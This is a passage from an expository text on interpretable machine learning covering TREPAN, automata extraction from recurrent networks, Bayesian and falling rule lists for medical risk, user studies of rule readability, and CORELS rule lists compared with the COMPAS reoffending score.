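7. Repeat from step 3 until no leaves need expanding or the tree contains 15 tests.

In step 3, TREPAN scores each leaf by multiplying the share of all cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree, then expands the leaf with the highest score. For example, a leaf with 40% of cases and a 25% disagreement rate scores 0.10, so TREPAN expands it before a leaf with 10% of cases and a 50% disagreement rate, which scores 0.05.

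TREPAN's main advantage over an ordinary tree learner is the artificial cases in step 4. An ordinary learner has fewer examples at each level of the tree. Splitting a dataset of 303 patients evenly four times leaves about 19 in each group, too few to choose another test reliably. TREPAN can generate as many cases as it needs because the network labels them.

But the program may generate unrealistic cases. It draws a value for each input variable separately, according to how often that value occurs in the training data, so it can combine values that rarely occur together. Craven's thesis describes a later version that re-estimates these frequencies for different parts of the tree, which preserves some of the relationships between variables.

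Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA, finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting US Congress members' party from their votes. They measured accuracy and fidelity on held-out examples and compared TREPAN's trees with those from C4.5, which learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
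|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Party from votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Someone who wanted a readable tree could therefore get a more accurate one by training a network and building a tree to imitate it than by learning a tree directly from the data. TREPAN's trees also contained fewer tests, especially for protein coding, but each M-of-N test can hold several conditions. Measured by conditions instead of tests, its promoter trees were about twice as large as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2), and its heart-disease trees were slightly larger.

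The fidelity figures should be compared with a baseline, because two accurate models agree on most cases even if they work in different ways. On promoters, a network that is right 90.6% of the time and a tree that is right 87.6% of the time would agree on about 81% of cases if their mistakes were unrelated. TREPAN's fidelity of 85.7% is not far above that. For heart disease, the same calculation gives about 72%, so TREPAN's 94.1% is much better evidence that the tree had captured the network's particular behavior.

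Since TREPAN uses only a model's outputs, it works on any model that classifies cases. In the thesis, Craven applied the later version to groups of 20 networks that jointly diagnosed telephone faults, and to a network that other researchers had trained to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. But the tree contains no information about the hidden units. If two networks gave the same outputs by different calculations, TREPAN would produce the same tree for both, apart from chance differences in the artificial cases. The tree is a surrogate for the network, an idea that researchers in the 2010s returned to with other simple models.

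### Automata from recurrent networks

The networks described so far receive their whole input at once. A recurrent network instead processes a sequence one symbol at a time. The outputs of some of its neurons, called state neurons, are fed back in with the next symbol and serve as its memory. If-then rules describe this process awkwardly, so researchers used finite automata.

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. For example, an automaton that rejects every string of zeros and ones with three zeros in a row needs four states: the string so far ends in no zeros, one zero, or two zeros, or it has already contained three in a row. A 1 sends the automaton from any of the first three states back to the first. It never leaves the fourth, and it accepts a string if it finishes in one of the other three.

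Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) extracted finite-state automata from trained recurrent networks in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. Omlin and Giles (1996) explain why this was possible in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained a network with four state neurons on the three-zeros task and plotted the neurons' outputs, which could take any value between 0 and 1. The outputs formed clusters, and Omlin and Giles hypothesised that each cluster corresponded to a state of an automaton.

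To find the states, their program divides each neuron's range into q equal intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, so four neurons with two intervals each give 2⁴ = 16 cells. The program starts the network in its initial state, feeds it each possible symbol and records which cell it moves to. Each new cell becomes a state, from which the program tries every symbol again. When no new cells turn up, a standard algorithm merges states wherever this doesn't change which strings the automaton accepts.

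Different values of q can produce different automata from the same network. Omlin and Giles look for the smallest q that gives an automaton consistent with all the training strings, partly because the number of cells grows quickly with q. Ten neurons with four intervals each would give more than a million cells, although a network usually visits only a few of them.

*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a related paper by Giles, Miller and colleagues, describes what was in effect a blind test. A program generated a random ten-state automaton, which the researchers did not look at. They trained networks on 1,000 strings labelled by the automaton, extracted automata using several values of q, and chose one that kept recurring across networks and settings. When they looked at the original automaton, it matched their choice exactly.

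The extracted automaton was also more accurate than the networks. The networks misclassified a small number of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually under 1%, while the automaton made no errors on strings of any length. It recovered the hidden rule exactly, but was a slightly inaccurate description of the networks because it left out their errors, much as the M-of-N rules had.

Those errors became more common on longer strings. In a separate experiment by Omlin and Giles, networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 0.84% of strings with up to 15 symbols, but 4.61% of random strings with 100 symbols. The researchers attribute this to the network's internal states becoming less stable as it reads more symbols. The automaton describes the procedure that the network approximates, but its states don't drift, so a user who relied on it to predict the network's behaviour would expect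 too few errors on long strings.

Barez and colleagues think this work resembles recent attempts to find circuits in language models, and they count both early automata papers as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability. The comparison is apt in that the program examines the network's internal states, whereas TREPAN uses only the network's outputs. But the automaton does not show which weights produce each transition.

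Craven observed in 1996 that automata extraction worked on simple languages but had not yet proved useful in real applications. Wang, Zhang, Giles and colleagues returned to the subject in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), noting that a model may need validation before use in fields such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav also worked on automata extraction in 2018.

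### Why rule extraction did not scale

Craven's thesis identifies several problems that grew with the size of the network. A method that writes rules for every hidden unit produces more rules for a network with more units, even if that network computes nothing more complicated than a smaller one, so the extra rules describe only how the network is built.

Rules for single units may also be hard to understand, even when there are few of them. Networks often represent one meaningful property across many units, and each unit may contribute to several properties. A rule can then correctly describe when a unit switches on but not match anything a person would recognise. Many units also take intermediate values, which an on-or-off rule cannot express.

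In 1995, Sebastian Thrun developed a method that could prove a rule correct for a very wide range of networks. It limited some inputs to set ranges and calculated the possible ranges of the other units. Because it treated the hidden units in a layer as independent, it failed to confirm some true rules. It also often produced rules that were too specific. Craven found that, across the field, the methods that worked on the most kinds of network were the least able to handle large problems.

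TREPAN limited the size of its trees, however large the network. This could make a tree less faithful to the network, because a complicated function may need a very large tree to describe it accurately. The trees also had to use the network's input variables, which suits medical records better than photographs, where the inputs are pixels.

Another approach suited networks that took images as input. Craven describes a 1993 study by Dean Pomerleau and David Touretzky of a network that steered a vehicle from road images of 30 by 32 pixels. They varied the position and angle of the road in the image and plotted how strongly each hidden unit responded. The network had 960 inputs, but the plot had only two dimensions, so a person could see at a glance which road positions and angles activated the unit.

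According to Mueller and colleagues, visualisation became popular in the 2000s as networks became too large for rule extraction. The shift accelerated after 2012, when researchers began to share much larger pretrained networks. Rule extraction was either too slow for these networks or gave results that were hard to interpret. Visualisation methods were fast and produced hypotheses about what a network responded to. Most did not change the network's internal parts, so they could not establish whether the network actually used the patterns that people saw in the pictures.

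## Stroke risk: a Bayesian rule list, and whether people understand such lists

While others turned to visualising networks, some researchers continued to learn rules directly from medical records, as the pneumonia team had done, and looked for alternatives to greedy search. Letham and colleagues, who produced the Titanic list, called their method Bayesian Rule Lists. They applied it mainly to predicting strokes, for which doctors already used a simple scoring system. They measured the lists' accuracy but did not test whether people understood them. Other researchers have since studied experimentally how people read rules and other simple models.

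### Learning a list without a greedy search

The method first uses a standard data-mining program to find candidate antecedents, which are all the combinations of conditions in the records that are common enough and short enough. For the stroke study, Letham and colleagues set the frequency threshold at 10% and allowed at most two conditions, which gave them about 2,200 antecedents.

Six rules chosen from 2,200 antecedents can form about 10²⁰ different lists, far too many to check one by one. The method therefore gives each list a score, called its posterior probability, and samples lists according to their scores:

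P(list | data) ∝ P(data | list) × P(list)

The last term, the prior, favours short lists with short rules. The user chooses roughly how many rules to expect (λ) and how many conditions per rule (η). For strokes the researchers chose λ = 3 and η = 1, so that the list would be about as complex as the existing clinical score. The prior probability that a list has m rules is proportional to λᵐ/m!, so three rules are about 4.4 times as probable as six. The prior also divides the probability for each length among all the lists of that length. There are far more long lists than short ones, so each long list gets a tiny share, and an extra rule has to improve the fit considerably to be worth adding.

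The other term, the likelihood, measures that fit. Before seeing the data, the method treats every level of risk on a line as equally likely. If s of the patients whom a line covers had a stroke and f did not, the line contributes

s! f! / (s + f + 1)!

and the likelihood is the product of these contributions. Suppose there are ten patients, five of whom had a stroke. A list that leaves them all on one line scores 5! × 5! / 11! = 1/2,772. A list that puts the five stroke patients on one line and the other five on another scores 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, which is 77 times as high. With so few patients, even that gain might not outweigh the prior's penalty for an extra rule. With thousands of patients, a useful rule easily outweighs it.

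To sample lists, the program starts with a random one and repeatedly proposes one of three changes: moving a rule to another position, adding an unused antecedent or removing a rule. It usually accepts a change that raises the list's posterior probability. It also accepts some that lower it, so that it doesn't get stuck on a list that no single change can improve. In the long run, it visits each list in proportion to that list's posterior probability. Unlike a greedy program, it can move or remove any rule at any step. It isn't guaranteed to find the best list, but later methods could provide that guarantee.

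To choose one list to print, the researchers then calculated the average number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule across the sampled lists, and picked the most probable list that was close to both averages. They didn't use the list with the highest posterior probability overall because the prior can make it much shorter than the typical sampled list.

The risk on each line comes from a simple count:

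risk = (patients with the outcome + 1) / (all patients on the line + 2)

The extra numbers work like two imaginary patients, one with the outcome and one without. In one rule from *Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2014), 196 of 230 irregularly shaped breast tumours in patients aged 60 or over (85.22%) were malignant. The formula gives 197/232, or 84.9%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 89%. The correction matters more when there are few patients. If a rule covered ten tumours and all were malignant, the estimate would be 11/12, or 92%, instead of 100%.

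### The stroke study

The stroke data came from claims to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Letham and colleagues selected every patient who had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely, and a year of records both before and after the diagnosis. Of these 12,586 patients, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The 4,148 input variables were age, gender and the presence or absence of 4,146 drugs and medical conditions in the patient's earlier records.

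The clinical score, CHADS2, uses only five facts about a patient. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. A newer version, CHA2DS2-VASc, adds vascular disease, being female and being 65 to 74.

The researchers split the patients into five groups and produced five lists, each trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. One of the lists was:

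| Order | Antecedent | Stroke risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hemiplegia and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| 2 | Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| 3 | Otherwise, transient ischaemic attack | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| 4 | Otherwise, blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| 5 | Otherwise, altered state of consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
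| 6 | Otherwise, 70 or younger | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| 7 | Everyone else (default) | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, often after a severe stroke. A cerebrovascular disorder indicates an earlier stroke, and a transient ischaemic attack is a "mini-stroke". The first three lines therefore cover a history of stroke from most to least severe, which any doctor would recognise as a warning. The prior favoured about three rules, but the data supported six. All five lists had seven lines and shared many antecedents, whereas greedy decision trees often change completely after small changes in the data.

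Letham and colleagues compared the lists' AUCs with those of the clinical scores and several standard methods, then repeated the comparison for women and men separately.

| Model | All patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many rule lists | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| Random forests | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
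| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.753 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| CART | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| C5.0 | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.539 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.701 |

On all patients, the single list clearly outperformed both clinical scores and both greedy tree learners. Its advantage over CHADS2 was much smaller for men, at 0.008, compared with a variation of about 0.03 between test groups. The comparison also favoured the list, because it was trained on the same database the test patients came from, while CHADS2 was developed elsewhere and calibrated on 1,733 patients.

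Logistic regression scored higher than the single list and trained in about three seconds, while the list took 21 minutes. Letham and colleagues did not count logistic regression as interpretable, although the pneumonia team had chosen it because people could read its weights. The version Letham's team used sets many weights to zero, so how easy it was to read would depend on how many of the 4,148 variables kept nonzero weights.

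### The most accurate version is unreadable

The 0.775 at the top of the table comes from a version of the method that averages a patient's predicted risk across every sampled list instead of producing a single list. The sample contains tens of thousands of lists, many of them repeats, and Letham and colleagues write that the averaged classifier is "no longer interpretable".

The method matched random forests only when it averaged many lists, which made it unreadable. Using a single list instead lowered the AUC by 0.019, or about two fewer correctly ranked pairs of patients in every hundred. Part of the gap probably arises because a seven-line list can give only seven different risks, so many pairs of patients tie, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking. Averaging many lists produces much finer distinctions.

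As a compromise, Letham and colleagues suggest predicting with the average and showing the user several individual lists as example explanations. But this gives up the main advantage of a rule list, that the explanation cannot differ from the calculation. A printed list might give a patient a 16% risk of stroke while the average gives 22%. The lists would then be post hoc explanations, and someone would have to measure how closely they match the average. They would still be closer to the model than an ordinary surrogate, since they are among the lists that the model averages.

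*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) found a similar problem in methods that add up the effects of many rules. Each rule was readable, but tracing a single prediction could take a lot of mental work. Several rules about the same variables could apply at once and push the prediction in opposite directions. Others used the same variable with different thresholds, so their effects added up with no clear boundary.

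The average is also more stable. Many lists can fit the same data almost equally well, and a small change in the data may change which one the program prints. Letham and colleagues recommend the average to users who are worried about this. For a doctor who wants to see the reasoning, the single list is a reasonable choice, since it is only slightly less accurate and still did better than CHADS2. The figure to quote for the single list is 0.756, not 0.775.

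### Recovering a known rule

Nobody knows the true rules for stroke, so the stroke study could not show whether the method finds them. Letham and colleagues tested this on artificial data, generating datasets of 100 to 5,000 cases from random five-rule lists. They measured how many rules they would have to add, remove or replace to turn each list the method sampled into the true one. The sampled lists came closer to the true list as the number of cases grew.

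On noughts and crosses, as described earlier, the method recovered all eight ways "X" can win in all five trials. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had set the method to favour lists of about eight rules with about three conditions each, which is the form of the answer, though it still had to find the right eight combinations. Logistic regression averaged 98% accuracy on the same boards, and random forests and a support vector machine averaged 99%.

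The eight-rule list explains the game but not how the random forest classifies boards. The forest made mistakes on boards that the list classified correctly, so it was not applying those rules. Even a forest with a perfect score might have reached its answers in another way. Recovering the algorithm inside a trained model requires examining that model, as researchers later did with a small neural network that had learned modular addition.

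### Falling rule lists

The risks in the stroke list do not always decrease from top to bottom. The fifth line has a slightly higher risk than the fourth, and the default has nearly twice the risk of the line above it. A doctor looking for the patients in most danger therefore has to read the whole list. Wang and Rudin developed falling rule lists, in which the risk never rises from one line to the next, so the doctor can start at the top and stop early.

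Their method enforces this by starting from the default and working upwards, multiplying the odds at each line by a number that is at least 1 to get the odds for the line above. If the default risk is 10%, for example, the odds are 1 to 9. Doubling them gives odds of 2 to 9, or a risk of about 18%, for the last rule before the default.

Wang and Rudin applied the method to about 8,000 hospital patients to predict which would return within 30 days. The first line covered patients who had bed sores and had missed appointments, of whom 33% returned. The default covered 3,031 patients, of whom fewer than 1% returned. By the printed counts, the first six lines covered 31% of the patients but about 80% of those who returned.

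The restriction did not reduce accuracy much on these data. The falling list's AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression, 0.79 for random forests and 0.52 for CART. The loss was larger on a spam dataset, where the falling list's AUC was 0.91 and that of random forests was 0.97. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (2017) later added mathematical limits on how well any list with a given beginning could perform.

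### Ordered lists and unordered rules

Wang and Rudin argued that doctors would find a falling list natural to use, but they did not test this with doctors. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, questioned whether rule lists are easy to understand. A rule in a list applies only when every earlier condition is false, so a reader has to remember the earlier rules to understand a later one. They proposed unordered sets of rules instead, in which each rule can be read on its own.

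They tested the idea on 47 Stanford students taking a data-mining course, who were familiar with if-then-else statements. Each student saw either an unordered set of rules or a Bayesian rule list, both from the same medical dataset, in which each patient had one of six diseases. The students answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether certain symptoms were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. They also described in their own words the patients with each of two diseases, and two evaluators judged the descriptions.

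| Task | Measure | Unordered rules | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a disease | Correct answers | 81% | 17% |
| Describing a disease | Average time | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| True or false | Correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Students who read the list often ignored the earlier lines when explaining a later one. Some also defined one disease by the absence of another, writing, for example, that a patient without lung cancer was likely to have depression.

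The difference in the descriptions is large, but it does not show that rule lists are worse for every purpose. Lakkaraju and colleagues were testing their own method, with one model of each kind. Describing everyone with a disease also suits unordered rules, because the reader can collect the rules that mention the disease. A doctor using the stroke list would usually need to find the line that applies to one patient, which the study did not test. The list in the study also distinguished six diseases, while the stroke list gives the risk of a single outcome.

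When rules are unordered, two rules with different predictions may apply to the same patient, so the method needs a way to break ties. It also needs a default prediction for when no rule applies. Across the three datasets in the study, between 14% and 22% of cases required a tie-break or a default. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that well-known rule-learning programs produce rules with such defects, and challenges the common belief that rule-based models are automatically interpretable.

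*No silver bullet* sets a stricter test for a readable model: a person should be able to find, by inspection alone, a set of facts that guarantees the prediction and contains nothing unnecessary. In the stroke list, this can be harder than finding the line that applies. For a 75-year-old with none of the listed conditions, the reason for the 8.7% prediction consists of six facts: the patient's age and the absence of each of the five conditions. For a 55-year-old with none of the conditions, four facts are enough, because age alone rules out the first and fifth lines and satisfies the sixth, which makes the absence of hemiplegia and altered consciousness irrelevant. A reader who listed every failed antecedent would give a correct reason, but one longer than necessary.

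### Are shorter rules better?

Much of the work on rule lists assumes that shorter ones are easier to understand. In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested this assumption with decision tables, trees and rules. According to the summary by Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, people gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident as the models became larger. The effect was weaker in some parts of the study, and it was unclear whether the participants knew anything about the models' subject matter.

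A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for a given input, and to predict how the output would change if the input changed. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose.

But a rule that is easy to apply may not be convincing. In a 1993 study, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because the rules seemed too short. In another study, 100 students found larger models more understandable when the subject was familiar, and smaller ones more understandable when it was not. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore measured plausibility, meaning how willing people were to accept a rule, separately from whether they could apply it.

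They recruited 390 people online, who made almost 3,000 judgments over five experiments. In the first, participants compared 158 pairs of rules, each with a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, which gave reasons to believe that a mushroom was edible, the short rule was based only on a smell of anise, and the longer one combined the gills, stalk, ring and spore colour. Participants rated which rule seemed more plausible, without checking whether either was true.

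Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the relationship between a rule's length and its plausibility on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values mean a preference for longer rules. The values were 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for the quality of life in cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People did not prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects.

Some participants may have misunderstood the word "and". "Friends and colleagues" can mean everyone in either group, but a rule that joins two conditions with "and" covers only cases that meet both. In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave new participants test questions that required the logical meaning. The share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained at 0.28 for mushrooms.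 Misreading "and" may therefore explain some of the preference, although the harder quiz may also have selected a different kind of participant.

A third experiment tested whether people noticed how much evidence supported a rule. Participants saw, for example, that one rule about films was right in 518 of 995 cases and another in 29 of 55. Both are about equally accurate (52% and 53%), but the first figure is much more reliable. Participants preferred rules with higher percentages and largely ignored the number of films. The stroke list shows an interval beside each risk, which may be harder to overlook than a count, but the experiment did not test intervals.

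### Readable models and mistakes

Being able to follow a model is most useful if it helps people use the model well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether it does in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 members of the public. Their models were linear formulas for the prices of New York apartments, not rule lists, but the same question applies to rule lists.

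In the first experiment, about 1,000 of the 1,250 participants saw one of four versions of a model that predicted apartment prices, and the rest had no model. The versions used either two or eight input variables and either showed or hid the model's weights. All four displayed the same predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference in behaviour among the four groups came from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the real price.

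People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing its predictions. However, they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-variable model followed that model's, although doing so would have helped. For ordinary apartments, participants with a model estimated prices more accurately than those without one, but less accurately than the model alone.

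The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected the prediction less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave much the same results.

Information overload seems to be why seeing the model's weights made participants worse at correcting its mistakes. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who later saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers displayed a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

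A readable model can help experts find mistakes in advance without helping its everyday users notice them, so this result is compatible with the pneumonia case, where a readable rule led doctors to a serious problem. Those doctors knew a great deal about asthma and were looking for faults before anyone used the model, while the people estimating apartment prices were members of the public handling one case after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that designers should test their models on users instead of relying on intuition.

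### Experiments from 2026

*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four ways of presenting models for loans and fraud: a short mathematical formula and three simplified rules. Whichever form they saw, participants correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of answers, but they found all three rules easier than the formula.

Their preferences depended on their profession. People who worked in finance or risk chose a rule based on the direction of each effect in 57% of assessments and point-based rules in 29%. AI researchers chose point-based rules in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. A developer who picks the form other developers find clearest may therefore pick the wrong one for its users.

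Identifying the effect of one condition is easier than working out a whole prediction. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested the harder task with 340 people recruited online. The researchers trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six input variables. They explained the networks to one group with small decision trees, to another with the weights of linear models, and to a third with a mixture of the two. Participants predicted the network's output, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory.

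| Data | Explanation | In view | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Tree | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine | Tree | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms | Weights | 65.6% | No significant difference |
| Wine | Weights | No significant difference | 72.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. The trees and weights were surrogates for the network, and the researchers chose test cases on which these surrogates agreed with it 90% of the time, so someone who applied an explanation perfectly would score about 90%. Participants scored well below that even with trees only two or three levels deep, and the difference in depth had no significant effect.

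In a smaller study that Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran first, people found rules harder to remember than weights. They said they remembered which variables raised or lowered the prediction, though not the exact weights. To use a tree from memory, they had to recall the right variables and thresholds in the right order. This difficulty matters more for a list that a doctor is meant to memorise than for one printed on a card.

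Which explanation worked better also depended on the data. When participants could see the explanation, the tree worked better for mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear. The weights worked better for wine when participants relied on memory. These figures probably overstate how well the general public would do, because the researchers excluded another 300 people after a basic comprehension test.

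Participants also had to alter one input variable to change the network's answer, much as a patient might ask what would lower a predicted risk. They found this harder than predicting the answer. For wine, those who had studied the weights succeeded in 43.6% of attempts, and those who had studied the tree in 26.8%.

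## Reoffending: provably optimal rule lists and the COMPAS score

The program that produced the stroke list could search widely, but it could not show whether a better list existed. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018) presented CORELS, a program that finds the best list of a given kind and proves that it is the best. They used it to test whether a secret commercial score used in American courts predicted crime any better than a few readable rules.

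### The COMPAS score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a tool from the company Northpointe, now called Equivant, that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. According to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023), states including Florida, New York, Wisconsin and California have used it. Its reoffending score covers the next two years and runs from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

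A COMPAS score requires answers to more than 130 questions, some taken from official records and others from the defendant. Questions on a sample survey include how often the person has moved in the past year and whether a parent ever went to prison. Northpointe does not publish the formula. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company released it. COMPAS is therefore opaque because it is a trade secret, and probably not because it is too complicated.

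In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. It reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, based partly on a regression model fitted to the scores. Northpointe defended the scores using different measures of fairness. ProPublica also published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness research, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019).

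Courts that use COMPAS implicitly assume that a transparent model would be less accurate. Angelino and colleagues wanted to test that assumption. When a greedy program produces a poor rule list, either no good list exists or the program failed to find it. They therefore wanted a search that could rule out having missed a good list.

### How CORELS finds the best list

CORELS gives every rule list a score and looks for the lowest:

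score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The default does not count as a rule. For the COMPAS data the researchers set λ at 0.005, so a rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the predictions, or those for about 31 of the 6,217 people in a training sample. Each line predicts the more common outcome among the training cases it covers.

The program chooses its rules from a fixed set of antecedents. The researchers described each defendant with 13 yes/no variables, such as being male or having more than three prior offences. Single variables and pairs of them gave about 122 antecedents. With 122, there are 122 × 121 × 120 = 1,771,440 ordered lists of three rules, few enough for a computer to check them all. But a proof that the best three-rule list beats all others must also cover longer lists. There are about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ lists of up to five rules,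 which would take a laptop nine hours to check, and 5 × 10²⁰ of up to ten rules, which would take 21 million years.

CORELS avoids most of this work because mistakes early in a list are permanent. The first matching rule decides each case, so a rule added further down cannot correct a mistake that an earlier rule has already made. Every list that begins with the same rules therefore has a score of at least

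lower bound = share of cases those rules misclassify + λ × number of those rules

The program uses this bound in a procedure called branch and bound. It starts with an empty list and extends it one rule at a time, recording the best complete list so far. If the lower bound of a partial list is no better than the best complete list's score, the program discards the partial list and every list that begins with it. Otherwise it tries every possible next rule. When no partial lists remain, the recorded list is the best overall.

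Suppose there are 1,000 defendants, λ is 0.01, and the best list so far has two rules and makes 300 mistakes. Its score is 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32. Another list starts with a rule that covers 700 people and misclassifies 315 of them. Any list that starts with this rule has a lower bound of 0.315 + 0.01 = 0.325, so none of them can improve on 0.32. With 122 antecedents, ruling them out eliminates 121 × 120 = 14,520 three-rule lists, along with all the longer ones.

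Another list starts with a rule that covers 300 people and is wrong about 60. If the list ended there and its default was wrong about 280 of the other 700 people, it would score 0.06 + 0.28 + 0.01 = 0.35, worse than 0.32. But its lower bound is only 0.07, because later rules might correct the default's mistakes. The program therefore keeps this list and extends it.

Other shortcuts speed up the search. If two partial lists contain the same antecedents in a different order, they cover the same people, so any later rules would have the same effect on both. The program keeps only the order with the lower bound. Without this check, the search on the COMPAS data took about eight times as long.

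The program also looks for people who are identical in the data but had different outcomes. If ten defendants have the same values for every variable and four reoffended, any list will be wrong about at least four. Counting these unavoidable mistakes raises the lower bound, so the program can discard more lists. When the researchers switched this check off, the search ran for over two hours and filled about 250 GB of memory without finishing.

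With all its shortcuts, CORELS examined about 28 million partial lists in roughly 36 seconds. It usually found the best list within a second or two and spent the rest of the time proving that no other list was better. The researchers estimate that the same search would have taken about two weeks on a computer from 1984, the year CART appeared.

### What the proof covers

The proof applies to the score on the training data. It does not guarantee that the list will be the most accurate for new defendants, so the researchers had to test its accuracy on them separately. The proof also applies only to the chosen λ and to lists built from the chosen antecedents. Angelino and colleagues divided ages into 18–20, 21–22, 23–25, 26–45 and over 45, so CORELS never searched lists that split defendants at age 30.

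The proof of optimality was not strictly necessary to answer the question about COMPAS, since one readable list that matches COMPAS shows that such lists exist, however it was found. The proof would have been more useful if CORELS had found no match, because it would have shown that no list of this kind could match COMPAS, ruling out a flaw in the search.

### Three rules compared with COMPAS

The researchers divided 6,907 of ProPublica's records into ten groups and produced ten lists, each trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth. Seven of the ten were the same as this list or similar to it:

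| Order | Antecedent | Charged with a new crime within two years? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male and aged 18–20 | Yes |
| 2 | Otherwise, aged 21–22 with 2–3 prior offences | Yes |
| 3 | Otherwise, more than three prior offences | Yes |
| 4 | Everyone else (default) | No |

The list predicts "yes" for a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences, because he matches the first line, and "no" for a woman of the same age with no earlier offences. The version that Rudin and others reprint has ages 21–23 in the second line.

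The ten lists had an average accuracy of 0.665 on defendants held back for testing. COMPAS had an accuracy of 0.660 on the same people when the researchers counted medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. The difference is three or four people in a test group of 692, and accuracy varied much more from one test group to another. Eight other methods, including random forests and logistic regression, did about equally well, with no statistically significant differences.

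When the researchers also excluded sex, leaving only age and prior offences, CORELS produced the same two-rule list from all ten training samples. It predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three prior offences and for people under 25 with two or three. The list's accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. Dressel and Farid reached a similar result in 2018 with logistic regression on the same two variables.

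The comparison favours the rule lists in one respect, because CORELS learned from other defendants in the same county, whereas Northpointe assigned its scores before anyone knew the outcomes. The comparison also reduces the ten COMPAS levels to two, so a 5 and a 10 both count as "yes". A judge who sees the original scores can tell them apart, but the rule list gives only a yes or no. The result still shows that, for a yes/no prediction in Broward County, the secret formula and its long survey gave no advantage over age and criminal record.

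### Error rates by race

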